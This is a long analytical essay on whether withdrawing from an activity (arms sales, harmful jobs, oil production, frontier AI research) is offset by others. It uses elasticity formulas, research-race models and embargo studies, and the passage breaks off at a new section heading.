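# "Someone else will do it": testing whether a firm, worker or lab that withdraws is replaced

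## What the claim says and what would make it true

The substitution claim is that if one party withdraws from an activity, others will take its place and the outcome will be unchanged. Governments that export weapons, people who work in contested industries and companies that build advanced AI have all relied on some form of it. Philosophers have argued about it since the 1970s, mostly over whether it excuses the person who makes it. Whether it is true in a given case is a question of fact, but their examples usually assume the answer.

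The claim is most familiar from arms sales. In October 2018, when Saudi Arabia was suspected of killing the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, President Donald Trump defended a $110 billion arms deal with the kingdom. He argued that if the Saudis did not buy American equipment, they would buy from Russia, China or somewhere else, according to The Hill's *Trump defends $110B US arms sale to Saudi Arabia*. A month later he wrote that Russia and China would be "the enormous beneficiaries" of a cancellation, Fortune (2018) reported. Philip Hammond, then British foreign secretary, made a similar argument in 2014, after Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters. The political philosopher Christensen quotes him in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* as saying, "They could buy CS gas from the US."

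A job applicant can reason the same way. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes people who are considering a job in, say, a harmful part of finance and ignore the harm because they think someone else would take the job anyway. Anthropic, an AI company, makes a similar argument in the constitution that describes the values it wants its Claude models to have. As Lawfare quotes it, Anthropic reasons that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave the field to developers who care less about safety.

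All of these claims could turn out to be wrong. Trump's prediction fails if Saudi Arabia ends up with fewer or weaker weapons after the United States refuses to sell to it. The applicant's prediction fails if the post stays empty. Hammond's remark that Hong Kong *could* buy gas elsewhere does not establish that it would have bought the same amount. Anthropic's premise does not specify a date, so powerful AI might be coming regardless of what any one company does and still arrive a year later without that company.

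It also matters when someone makes the claim. Christensen separates the seller who argues beforehand that a sale will make no difference from the seller who argues afterwards that it made none. In one of Christensen's hypothetical cases, the evidence before the sale suggests that no rival is offering the weapons in the same quantity or at the same price. The exporter sells anyway and later learns that a rival was offering them. The claim was true, but the exporter had no grounds for believing it when the sale was made. A forecast has to rest on what the seller could know at the time, while a later judgment needs an estimate of what would have happened without the sale, which nobody observes directly.

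### Five questions

"Someone else will do it" is too vague to check until it is split into five questions: who would step in, how much they would do, how soon, how well and on what terms, and whether the withdrawal would change anyone else's conduct.

A named substitute is easier to investigate than an unspecified "someone". Trump named two, Russia and China, so one can check whether they make comparable equipment, want to sell it and could deliver it. 80,000 Hours recommends that job applicants ask the employer what it would do if it could not hire them.

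The total amount sold is harder to settle, because it may fall even if substitutes take every order. Christensen points out that an extra seller in an arms market can push prices down, which lets an oppressive regime buy more. If that seller withdraws, the price may rise, and purchases would then fall by an amount that depends on elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price.

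The claim often leaves out timing. A country that receives its aircraft three years late ends up with the same air force, but it may have fought a war or negotiated without those aircraft in the meantime.

Quality and terms cover everything that a count of units leaves out, namely performance, price, training, spare parts and restrictions on use. When Trump defended the Saudi deal, he called American weapons "the best equipment in the world" and predicted in the same sentence that the Saudis would buy from others. If the praise was accurate, the replacement would have been worse and the outcome would have been different.

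The remaining question is whether a refusal changes what others do. It is easy to overlook because it concerns parties who are not competing for the place. A refusal may encourage others to refuse, or it may prompt a rival to expand. As Christensen states it, the exporter's argument requires both that a second government would have made the sale and that the first could have done nothing to change that. Politicians tend to leave out the second condition, which fails if the first government could have persuaded the other to hold back too.

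### Offset and net effect

Two quantities make the answers comparable. The *offset* is the share of the withdrawn activity that others make up. The *net effect* is what changes in the total after they have responded, equal to the amount withdrawn minus the amount made up:

offset = amount made up ÷ amount withdrawn

net effect = amount withdrawn − amount made up

Suppose a country buys 1,000 armoured vehicles a year, 200 of them from one supplier, and that supplier stops selling. If other suppliers sell an extra 150, the offset is 75% and the net effect is 50 fewer vehicles a year. The table shows this case and four others.

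| Change in other suppliers' sales | Offset | Net effect (fall in the total) | New yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +200 | 100% (full substitution) | 0 | 1,000 |
| +150 | 75% (partial substitution) | 50 | 950 |
| 0 | 0% (no substitution) | 200 | 800 |
| −50, because another supplier also cuts its sales | −25% | 250 | 750 |
| +220, because a rival expands | 110% | −20 | 1,020 |

Only the top row fits the substitution claim as people usually make it. Partial substitution covers everything between 0% and 100%, so evidence that *some* replacement occurred does not show where in that range a case falls. The last two rows lie outside that range and arise when the withdrawal changes what others do beyond filling the gap.

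A single yearly figure can also mislead. If the other suppliers need two years to set up production and then sell their extra 150 vehicles a year, they replace 450 of the 1,000 vehicles withdrawn over five years. The offset is 75% in each of the last three years but 45% over the whole period. Any estimate therefore needs a stated period and unit. If the substitutes break down more often, counting all vehicles gives a higher offset than counting only working ones.

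### Why a filled place does not show an unchanged total

People usually support the claim of full substitution with evidence that the place was filled, either because the company hired someone else or because the customer signed with another supplier. That evidence shows who stepped in but leaves most of the other questions open.

The new employee had probably been working somewhere else. In a thesis on this problem, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) calls it "Simple Analysis" to compare a worker only with the person who would take the job instead. Todd objects that the replacement also leaves a post, which a third person takes, and so on. For example, an industry might have 100 specialist engineers, with everyone who has the right training already employed. One of them quits the industry. The firm hires a substitute from a competitor within a month, the competitor hires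 from a third firm, and the third firm finds nobody. The original vacancy is filled, but the industry has 99 engineers. If the third firm instead hires a newcomer from another field, the industry is back to 100 and the other field is one short.

Contracts can work in the same way. A new supplier with spare capacity, one that can soon produce more without a large rise in cost, can add to the total. A supplier already at full capacity can only serve the new customer by making an existing one wait. Whether that counts as full substitution depends on which total is measured, because the new customer's arsenal is as large as it would have been, but the number of weapons in the world has fallen.

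80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. It later apologised. Its article gives further reasons for caution, since an employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary, and the top candidate may be much better than the next. A person's true impact is therefore smaller than it looks, but by an unknown amount, and a large harm would still be large if replacement halved it.

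Conversely, a post that stays empty does not prove that the work went undone, because the employer may have divided it among the remaining staff.

### Williams, Glover and MacAskill

The best-known philosophical case comes from Bernard Williams's 1973 attack on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. In the abridged version, *Against Utilitarianism*, George is a newly qualified chemist in poor health, with small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, but George objects to such research. The colleague replies that the job and the laboratory will still exist if George refuses, and that the post will certainly go to a rival who is likely to pursue the work with greater zeal. Williams argues that, on these facts, a utilitarian must tell George to accept and must treat the answer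 as obvious. He thinks this leaves out the important idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. The example assumes that George knows what will happen if he refuses, which real applicants hardly ever do.

Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" examines this excuse, opening with a weapons scientist and British arms for South Africa. The paper, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003), separates "someone else will do it" from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers the second excuse by imagining 100 bandits who raid a village of 100 people, each with a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, yet all the food is gone, and each bandit has taken as much as if he had emptied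 one bowl. The harm should therefore be divided among those who cause it, with no one's share treated as zero. The same applies to a small net effect, so a supplier whose exit cuts a country's purchases by 5% has not shown that it made no difference.

Glover has a more limited reply to "someone else will do it". Even when another scientist would take the job, accepting it may still have worse consequences overall. The scientist who refuses can look for useful research instead, whereas the other candidates may not care whether their work is useful. A refusal on principle may also slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues. Glover pays particular attention to *spirals*, in which each person's choice affects the next person's, as when falling demand for a currency destroys confidence and so reduces demand further. It is often impossible to know where a spiral begins. Glover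 concedes that side effects might instead favour taking the job, for example if the scientist is obscure and has a large family to support and no other prospects.

Williams is more sceptical that George's example would influence anyone, because George is not a public figure and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. This is a disagreement about facts, so experiments and past refusals can help settle it.

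MacAskill (2013) brought the argument into discussions of career choice in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. MacAskill imagines Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week working for a charity. Charity jobs are competitive, so if Sophie declines, someone slightly less efficient will take the post and save perhaps nine. Sophie would therefore save only one additional life a week, an offset of 90%. This figure is only an illustration, and MacAskill later assumes a 50% offset when estimating a typical graduate's impact. MacAskill then applies the reasoning to harm. Sophie could work as an engineer for a petrochemical company and give much of her salary away. Someone else would otherwise do the job, so her taking it leaves nobody worse off and makes the recipients of her donations better off.

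That conclusion depends on two factual assumptions, that the company can fill the post with someone else and that Sophie would do no more harm in it than that person. MacAskill supports the first by observing that more people want such jobs than can have them, and treats the second as likely. Both are open to doubt, partly because of what MacAskill writes elsewhere in the paper. If a charity with good selection criteria picks the most effective candidate, an oil company presumably does too, so Sophie's refusal would leave it with a slightly worse engineer. MacAskill also says that controversial careers pay well because many people are reluctant to enter them. If reluctance raises wages, refusals cost the employer money, though one refusal adds very little. MacAskill grants in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complicated than in the example, but sets this aside because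 it does not affect the philosophical point. It may greatly affect the answer for someone deciding about an actual job.

Even if the premise is true and the offset is exactly 100%, the moral question is still open. 80,000 Hours gives the example of shooting a man just before a hitman would, which most non-consequentialist theories hold to be wrong. Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, argues that a sale can insult a regime's victims even when it adds nothing to the regime's power. Glover leans the other way, and warns that a person who insists on clean hands may leave others worse off. Christensen also distinguishes exporters who would sell only if the sale made no difference from exporters who would sell regardless. The truth of the claim doesn't affect the second group's decision, whatever they tell the public. None of these arguments helps establish whether a substitute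 would have appeared.

### When the replacement would be worse

George's colleague asserts that someone else will take the job and that this person will push the research harder. Anthropic's argument has the same two parts, that powerful AI may be coming regardless and that other developers would be less careful with it. The second part matters because staying does some good if the replacement would be worse, but makes no difference if the replacement would be equivalent.

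A replacement can be "worse" in two senses. One who is worse at the job builds fewer or poorer weapons, which reduces the harm, while one with worse motives may increase it. George's rival is supposed to be at least as capable as George and less scrupulous, but evidence that somebody would fill the post supports neither claim. Supporting them requires evidence about who the likely replacement is and how that person behaves in similar work. It also has to be shown that the present holder's scruples make a practical difference, which requires some freedom to act on them. MacAskill cites Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his munitions factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Glover considers a weapons scientist who works just hard enough to avoid dismissal, and doubts that someone can keep up this deception without it spreading to the rest of their life.

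The two assertions are in some tension, because a company that says its rivals are ready to do the same work, but less safely, is stressing both how similar they are and how they differ. Both assertions can be true, since rivals might match the company in engineering but take fewer precautions. In that case, the offset for the pace of development and the offset for safety work need separate estimates.

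## How to calculate the share that others will make up

Anyone who makes the substitution claim before a withdrawal is predicting an offset. If suppliers sell similar goods at a common price, a rough prediction needs only two elasticities. If several labs are racing towards the same discovery, a withdrawal changes the date of the discovery rather than a quantity, so the calculation is different.

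### The market formula

Suppose a seller with 1% of a market stops selling. At the old price, buyers want slightly more than the remaining sellers offer, so the price rises. The higher price leads other sellers to sell more and buyers to buy less. It stops rising once these responses together close the 1% gap.

Let S be the other sellers' elasticity of supply and D the buyers' elasticity of demand, written as a positive number. If the price rises by x%, the others sell about S × x% more and buyers buy about D × x% less. The gap closes when

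S × x + D × x = 1, so x = 1 ÷ (S + D)

The others' extra sales are S × x% of the market. As a share of the 1% withdrawn, that is

offset = S ÷ (S + D)

*Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) derives the same formula for oil, where economists call the offset "leakage". If S is 2 and D is 0.5, withdrawing 1% of supply raises the price by 0.4%. The others then sell 0.8% more and buyers buy 0.2% less, so the offset is 80%. If S and D are both 0.5, the price rises by 1% and the offset is 50%.

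| Others' supply (S) | Buyers' demand (D) | Price rise for each 1% withdrawn | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1% | 50% |
| 0 (no spare capacity) | 0.5 | 2% | 0% |
| Unlimited at the current price | 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0 (buyers ignore the price) | 2% | 100% |

Full substitution therefore happens only if the other sellers can supply any amount at the existing price, or if buyers will pay any price to get the same quantity. Prest and colleagues consider both implausible for oil, although supporters of drilling in the United States have argued that other producers would replace every barrel. Even buyers who ignore the price lose something, because they pay more for what they get. A government with a fixed arms budget has to buy about 1% less when prices rise by 1%, so D is 1, and even with S at 2 the offset is only 67%.

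The formula is an approximation for a small seller. A large seller leaves fewer rivals to respond, so the rivals' elasticity has to be multiplied by their share of the market. If the seller has 20% of the market, the S of 2 becomes 1.6 and the offset falls from 80% to 76%. The formula also assumes that the seller would otherwise have kept producing. As Prest and colleagues point out, closing an oil field that was about to close anyway changes nothing, whatever the elasticities are.

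The offset depends only on the ratio between the two elasticities, so it is hard to pin down when both are small. CEPR's *The Impact of OPEC on Climate Change*, an article from a Washington think tank, applies the formula to production cuts by the oil exporters' cartel, using elasticities from a Federal Reserve survey of the literature. A supply elasticity of 0.02 and a demand elasticity of 0.13 give an offset of 13%, while 0.26 and 0.08 give 76%, though all four values would usually be called inelastic. Most of the estimates in the survey give an offset between 27% and 54%.

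Elasticities also grow with time, because sellers can build new capacity and buyers can find alternatives. Prest and colleagues recommend long-run figures for the whole market. A figure from one region can mislead, and they expect American supply, with its shale oil, to be more responsive than the world average. *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) models an extra tax on oil production that only the OECD countries, most of them rich, adopt. Producers elsewhere would make up 16–37% of the reduction in the short term and 58–82% by the end of the century, as the higher price led them to find and develop new fields. The low end of each range applies if buyers are more responsive.

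If the replacement is more harmful than the original, the share of harm restored is the offset multiplied by the replacement's relative harm per unit. In CEPR's example, the offset is 50% and the replacement oil is 20% dirtier, so other producers restore 60% of the emissions and the cut avoids 40%. The same calculation applies to any argument that the alternative supplier would be worse. At an offset of 80%, a replacement only 25% more harmful per unit cancels the whole benefit of withdrawing, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. At an offset of 50%, the replacement would have to be twice as harmful to cancel it.

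For oil, the evidence suggests that withdrawal usually still reduces emissions. Prest and colleagues ran 1.53 million simulations, drawing elasticities and emissions figures from the published ranges, and taking a barrel off the market cut emissions in nearly 99% of them. In their central estimates, the reduction is roughly 40–50% of the barrel's own emissions, though the company withdrawing it might want to claim all of them.

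### The same formula for a worker

For a worker, the price is the wage. When someone leaves an industry, the wage rises very slightly, which attracts other workers and leads employers to cut some posts. The offset is again S ÷ (S + D), where S is the other workers' elasticity of supply and D is the employers' elasticity of demand. The industry loses the remaining fraction of a job. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) applies the same reasoning in reverse to someone who joins an industry. If the two elasticities are equal, each entrant adds half a job. Todd, in a comment on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, puts the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8 of a job, or offsets of 80% to 20%.

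The figure of half a job is an average over many cases. Employers do not recalculate wages whenever one person resigns, so most single departures have no visible effect on pay. But if losing 1,000 workers would change what employers do, some of those departures must trigger the change, and 80,000 Hours reasons that each departure has an expected effect of a thousandth of the total. For example, an employer might review salaries only after every tenth resignation. Nine of the ten people who left would see no reaction and might conclude that leaving made no difference, but none of them could have known beforehand whether they would be the tenth.

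80,000 Hours also made informed guesses about which elasticity is larger in particular fields. Bankers and consultants have skills that other industries want, so they move easily when pay changes, and an extra entrant probably adds less than half a job. People who work for charities often care about working there and are slower to leave, so an extra entrant probably adds more than half a job.

The formula does not apply in some fields. Britain has a nearly fixed number of training places for doctors each year and more qualified applicants than places, so if one applicant withdraws, another takes the place, and the offset in the number of trainees is close to 100%. The quota does not fix the number of practising doctors, so the formula applies again when a qualified doctor leaves medicine. At the other extreme, some firms hire everyone who meets their standard, and a person who turns them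 down may not be replaced at all.

80,000 Hours found in 2014 that S and D can rarely be looked up for a particular field, such as weapons engineering. To measure how employers respond to wages, an economist needs an event that changes the supply of workers and nothing else, and such events are rare. Most of the best-known studies instead measure how total employment responds to tax and welfare reforms, and find elasticities between about 0.13 and 0.45. Those figures combine the responses of workers and employers, whereas the formula has a separate term for each. They also describe people choosing between a job and no job. An engineer choosing between a weapons firm and a car firm has a much closer alternative, so the elasticity for one industry is likely to be higher.

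Even narrow studies produce very different estimates. One study put the elasticity of nurses' supply to a single hospital at 1.3 to 3.8, and a later one put it at 0.1. If D were 0.5, the offset would be 72–88% on the earlier estimate and 17% on the later one. Neither figure shows how many people would enter nursing if one nurse left the profession, because a single hospital can recruit from nearby hospitals. Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique (2025), in *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous*, allow labour supply to differ between occupations. This is closer to the elasticity required for the formula, but an occupation such as engineering still covers many industries.

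You can judge whether an elasticity is high or low without a published figure. Employers' demand for a type of worker tends to be elastic when machines or other staff can do the work, and when customers would buy less of the product if its price rose. A weapons programme with a guaranteed budget and few substitutes for its specialists would have a low D. Whether its offset is high then depends on S, which reflects how many people with the right training would join for slightly more pay. These judgements usually give a range, such as 40–80%, which is enough to reject a claim of exactly 100%.

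### Races to a discovery

In a research race, people usually want to know how much later the first success would come if one lab dropped out. In the simplest model, each lab has a constant chance of success per unit of time, however long it has been working. Suppose each of four labs has a yearly rate of 0.1. A lab working alone would have about a 9.5% chance of succeeding in any given year and would wait ten years on average. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), an early model of this kind, treats the labs' chances as independent, so their rates add up. Four labs have a combined rate of 0.4, and the expected wait for the first success is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 years.

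| Case | Combined yearly rate | Expected wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs | 0.40 | 2.50 years | none |
| One leaves and its resources leave the field | 0.30 | 3.33 years | 10 months |
| One leaves and half its resources go to rivals | 0.35 | 2.86 years | about 4 months |
| One leaves and all its resources go to rivals | 0.40 | 2.50 years | none |

The offset is the share of the departing lab's rate that its rivals gain. It depends mostly on what happens to the staff, computers and money that the lab gives up. The delay caused by a withdrawal also depends heavily on the number of labs. If each lab has the same rate in both cases, losing one of two labs delays the first success by five years on average, while losing one of ten delays it by about six weeks.

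The ten-month figure is an average of two very different outcomes. With four equal labs, there is a three in four chance that another lab would have been first anyway, so the departure doesn't change the date. If the leaver would have been first, which has a one in four chance, the discovery comes from one of the other three labs an average of 40 months later. A quarter of 40 months is 10 months. So if one lab leaves and the discovery still comes on time, that is only weak evidence that the lab was unimportant.

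Several assumptions behind these numbers are doubtful. One is that a dollar or a chip is equally productive wherever it goes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes diminishing returns, so that four times the computing power only doubles the pace of research. If the success rates in the example followed the same rule and the three remaining labs divided everything the fourth had used, the delay would be nearly five months instead of the zero shown in the table.

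A constant chance of success also means that a lab that started yesterday is as likely to succeed tomorrow as one that started ten years ago. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) drops this assumption and lets a firm's chances grow with what it has learned. On that view, the departure of an experienced lab is a greater loss than the departure of a newcomer with the same budget, unless its staff take their knowledge to rivals.

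Rivals may also change their own pace. Doraszelski describes how the publicly funded Human Genome Project worked much faster and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after the company Celera challenged it in 1998. If a challenger speeds up its rival, the challenger's departure may let the rival slow down. The offset would then be negative, and the delay would be longer than the table shows.

Gan's model contains a response of this kind. Three AI labs each devote 50% of their computing power to research that makes their models more capable, and Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at 75% as an illustration. When one lab cuts this research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. If the other two had stayed at 50%, it would have fallen to about 61% by Gan's formulas, so most of the improvement comes from the first lab's own cut. A rule that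 bound all three would lower the probability to 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves 27% of the possible reduction. The rivals' response depends on the size of the commercial prize, and with a smaller prize they can speed up instead. These results concern risk and do not translate directly into months of delay.

### When the order is fixed

The opposite assumption is that everyone knows who will arrive first. Suppose one lab will reach a certain capability in 24 months and its rivals in 27, 31 and 36. If the leader drops out, the capability arrives in month 27, so the delay is three months, which is the leader's lead. If any follower drops out instead, there is no delay. If the leader and the runner-up both drop out, the delay is seven months, even though the leader's exit alone would cause a delay of three months and the runner-up's alone would cause none.

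*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues) explains when firms in a race keep their order. In one model, a firm's chance of discovery depends only on how long it has been researching, and all firms work at the same maximum speed. The firm that started first then stays ahead for as long as it continues. The order can change if research has several stages and a follower gets lucky in an early one, or if firms learn of their rivals' progress only after a delay. The paper also gives a reason for caution about the rule for leaders. When two firms could not both make a profit and the follower cannot overtake, the follower gives up at the start. If the leader later withdrew, no rival would be close behind, and the delay could be far longer than any lead an observer might have measured.

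Both models are special cases of one calculation. If the other labs' dates stay the same, the expected delay is the chance that the leaver would have been first, multiplied by its average lead in those cases. With four equal labs and random success, that is 25% of 40 months. With a fixed order, it is the leader's whole lead if the leader withdraws and zero if any other lab does. If a lab with a 40% chance of being first and an average lead of three months withdrew, the expected delay would be about five weeks. Leads among American AI companies may well be about that long, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

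The calculation fails when spillovers make the other labs' dates depend on the lab that leaves. Suppose the runner-up expects to arrive in month 27 only because it will copy methods from the leader that save it four months. Without the leader it arrives in month 31, and the delay is seven months instead of three. If a lab in fourth place publishes a technique that saves the leader two months, removing that lab delays the result by up to two months, even though it was never going to win. Demand can also spill over, for example when investors finance a company's competitors because its product is popular.

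In an extreme version of Gan's model, every lab publishes its findings immediately and all of them work from one shared frontier. With three labs at the original pace, the period that Gan studies lasts 18 months. If one lab stopped and the other two carried on as before, the period would last a little over 20 months under Gan's formula. If the three labs had separate frontiers, one lab's exit would not delay the first arrival, because the other two would still finish in month 18. Real labs fall between complete secrecy and complete publication, so an estimate of the effect of one lab's exit has to include what its rivals learn from it.

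### Measuring the offset after a withdrawal

Prest and colleagues note that nobody can trace an extra barrel of oil back to the well whose closure prompted it. An observer sees only total sales before and after the closure, and has to work out the offset from those.

The usual method is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in the affected case with the change over the same period in a comparison group of similar cases without a withdrawal. In the earlier example, a country bought 1,000 armoured vehicles a year, 200 of them from a supplier that then stopped selling. Three years later, the country was buying 990 a year, including 200 from a new supplier. Meanwhile, similar countries that lost no supplier had increased their purchases.

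| | Before | Three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country that lost its supplier | 1,000 | 990 | −10 |
| Average of comparison countries | 1,000 | 1,080 | +80 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −90 |

The successor's contract suggests an offset of 100%. The country's own total, which fell by 10, suggests 95%. But if the country would otherwise have bought 1,080 vehicles like its peers, the net effect is a loss of 90 and the offset is (200 − 90) ÷ 200, or 55%. The other suppliers did sell 190 more vehicles than before, but they would have sold 80 of those anyway. (If the original supplier would have shared in the growth and sold 216, the offset is 58%.)

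This estimate is reliable only if, without the withdrawal, the country would have followed the same trend as the comparison group. Analysts can't prove this, but they can check whether the two moved together in the years before the withdrawal. They can also check how much the comparison countries differ from each other. If their purchases ranged from 900 to 1,250, a total of 990 could easily be due to chance.

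Ahlvik and colleagues used this method on 84 reforms of oil production taxes between 2000 and 2019. Many oil companies work in several countries, so the researchers could compare the same company's behaviour where the tax changed and where it did not. A tax rise of one percentage point reduced spending on exploration by 2.6%. The researchers found no evidence that companies had moved their exploration across a border, which would have made the effect look larger than it was. Conventional fields already in production showed no response, so measuring only their output in the following years would have missed the main effect, which was that companies found less oil for the future.

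Arms purchases need a long period too, because deliveries can come years after the contract. In the first year after an embargo begins, a country may still be receiving old orders from the supplier that left, which makes the embargo look useless. It may also be waiting for new orders from the replacement, which makes the embargo look more effective than it is. Buyers who expect an embargo may stock up beforehand, which raises the "before" figure, lowers the "after" figure and so exaggerates the net effect.

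The hardest problem is that withdrawals are not random. Governments often impose arms embargoes on countries that are already at war, and a country at war wants more weapons. Suppose that the war alone would have raised purchases in the example to 1,150. The 990 vehicles are then 160 fewer than the country would have bought without the embargo, and the offset is 20%. The comparison with countries at peace gave 55%, which made the embargo look much weaker than it was. If the war was ending or the government was running out of money, purchases would have dropped anyway, and the same comparison would make the embargo look stronger than it was. A better comparison group would be countries in similar wars that kept their suppliers. A supplier that left for reasons unrelated to the buyer, such as bankruptcy, would provide an even better test.

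The withdrawal may also affect the comparison group. If the new supplier was already at full capacity and diverted vehicles from the comparison countries, those countries' purchases fall too, and the loss to the embargoed country looks smaller than it is. In a world market every buyer and seller faces the new price, so there may be no unaffected group. This is why Ahlvik and colleagues, who could observe how companies responded to taxes, had to use a model to calculate the worldwide offset. The race to build more capable AI raises the same difficulty, because the leading labs all compete in it and there is no second race to compare it with.

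## Arms exports: what happened when suppliers refused

An exporter can refuse to sell on its own or join others in an embargo. A joint embargo includes some of the countries that would otherwise have replaced the exporter, so it can reduce a country's arms imports even where a lone refusal would not. Politicians usually make the substitution claim about a lone refusal. When Trump defended the Saudi deal, for example, he predicted that Russia and China would make the sales if the United States stopped. Most of the statistical evidence comes from joint embargoes, so it tests this claim only indirectly.

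*Measuring the Effectiveness of Arms Embargoes* (Brzoska, 2008) analysed 74 embargoes from 1990 to 2005 and found notable effects on the target's arms imports in about 30% of them. Joint embargoes succeeded more often than those imposed by a single country, and they were more likely to succeed when more countries took part and seriously tried to enforce them. One would expect this if other suppliers often replace those that withdraw, because each extra participant removes a possible replacement.

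### How much joint embargoes reduce

*Trade in Small Arms and Light Weapons* (Baronchelli, Caruso and Ricciuti, 2021) has the best estimates for this category of arms. The category includes pistols, mortars and portable anti-aircraft missiles. The paper uses 79,245 observations of trade between 9,275 pairs of countries from 1990 to 2017. Each observation is the value of these weapons exported from one country to another in a given year.

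They used a gravity model, a standard economic tool that predicts trade between two countries from their incomes, trade agreements and similar facts. They also allowed for the buyer's military spending and for civil war, which raised small-arms imports by about 20%. The model compares each pair of countries' trade across years, so permanent features such as distance cannot distort the result.

Small-arms imports were 33% lower when the buyer was under an embargo. The fall was 37% for EU embargoes, while UN embargoes had no statistically significant effect. Baronchelli and colleagues think EU embargoes work better because the EU is a smaller and more uniform group that can discipline its members.

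Their figures do not show that UN embargoes fail, though. The central estimate for a UN embargo is a fall of about 21%, with a margin of error from a 44% fall to a 10% rise. The margin for EU embargoes runs from a fall of about 19% to one of 51%, so the two ranges overlap a great deal. For military weapons alone, without hunting and sporting guns, the estimated fall under a UN embargo is 27%, although the evidence for it is weak.

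The offset depends on how much the embargoing countries had been selling, so a 33% fall in imports does not by itself mean an offset of 67%. Suppose these countries had supplied half of a country's small arms imports, then all stopped selling. If total imports fell by 33%, other suppliers replaced 17 of every 50 weapons withdrawn, an offset of 34%. If the embargoing countries had supplied 90%, the same fall would mean an offset of 63%.

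The average also gives a small trading relationship as much weight as a large one. The main estimates use the logarithm of recorded trade, and zero has no logarithm, so a pair of countries that stopped trading altogether drops out of the data. The 33% therefore leaves out any embargo that ended a country's sales completely.

*Stopping the legal flow of weapons* (Erickson, 2013) compared the sales of 22 leading arms exporters to 189 possible customers between 1981 and 2004. It found that embargoes reduced exports of both small arms and major weapons, even though no formal mechanism existed to punish governments that ignored them. For small arms, the effect of full embargoes appears only from about 1995. Cheating was not typical, but it did happen. By 1989 Britain, Spain, Italy and Germany had all broken their own bans on arming Iraq, and in the 1991 Gulf War coalition soldiers faced weapons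 that their own countries or allies had made. Compliance with UN embargoes has improved since the mid-1990s, according to SWP (2024), a German foreign policy institute, which credits reforms in the 2000s.

Erickson counted only what the embargoing governments sold, so the finding covers the amount withdrawn but not how much of it other countries made up.

### Weapons that arrive next door

Replacement weapons can also enter an embargoed country through a neighbouring one. The embargoed country's recorded imports would then fall by more than its real supply, so an offset calculated from the records would be too low.

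Baronchelli and colleagues found no sign of this. Countries did not import more small arms when a neighbour was under an embargo, and they imported about a tenth less when it was a UN embargo. Bove and Böhmelt (2021), in *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, found the opposite for major weapons. They used difference-in-differences to compare countries whose neighbour was at war and under an embargo with countries whose neighbour was at war but not under one. The first group imported about 70% more.

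| | Baronchelli and colleagues | Bove and Böhmelt |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Small arms and light weapons | Major weapons such as aircraft, armoured vehicles and ships |
| Measure | Dollar value, from customs records | Volume of deliveries, including gifts |
| Period | 1990–2017 | 1960–2018 |
| Embargoes | Voluntary and mandatory | Mandatory UN and EU embargoes only |
| Comparison | Importers of all kinds | Neighbours of countries at war without an embargo |
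| Neighbours' imports | No increase | About 70% higher |

Differences in the data may explain part of the disagreement. Customs records contain only what governments choose to report, so if a neighbour secretly buys rifles and passes them on, the records may show neither step. Bove and Böhmelt used the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) database, which tracks deliveries of large weapons, and these are much harder to hide.

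The type of weapon may matter too. A lorry can carry rifles over an unguarded border, but a government can hardly lend out a squadron of jets unnoticed. When neighbours of an embargoed country buy extra major weapons, they might therefore be doing so more from fear of the war next door than to smuggle them. Bove and Böhmelt tried to rule this out by including only countries that bordered a war. They also found that the neighbours of embargoed countries did not become involved in more conflicts with other states, but those neighbours could still have armed themselves against a threat that never arrived.

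The type of weapon is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Bove and Böhmelt report that a further check on small arms agreed with their main result. For that check they counted deals, whereas Baronchelli and colleagues measured the value of deals, and a country can make more deals without spending more. *Friends and Neighbors in the Arms Trade* (Predictive Heuristics, 2014), which analyzed Erickson's embargo data, also found that imports rose in countries near an embargoed one.

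In a separate test, Bove and Böhmelt followed individual exporters and found that when one sold less to the embargoed country, it tended to sell more to that country's neighbours. This could be deliberate diversion, or a company with unsold stock finding a new customer nearby. Bove and Böhmelt have no direct evidence that any of the extra weapons crossed into the embargoed country, and they do not know what share might have. In 2005 the UN accused Rwanda and Uganda of routinely breaking the embargo on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and both denied it.

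I would read the two studies together as showing that joint embargoes do reduce supplies, by an amount that official figures may exaggerate.

### Whether other exporters would be willing

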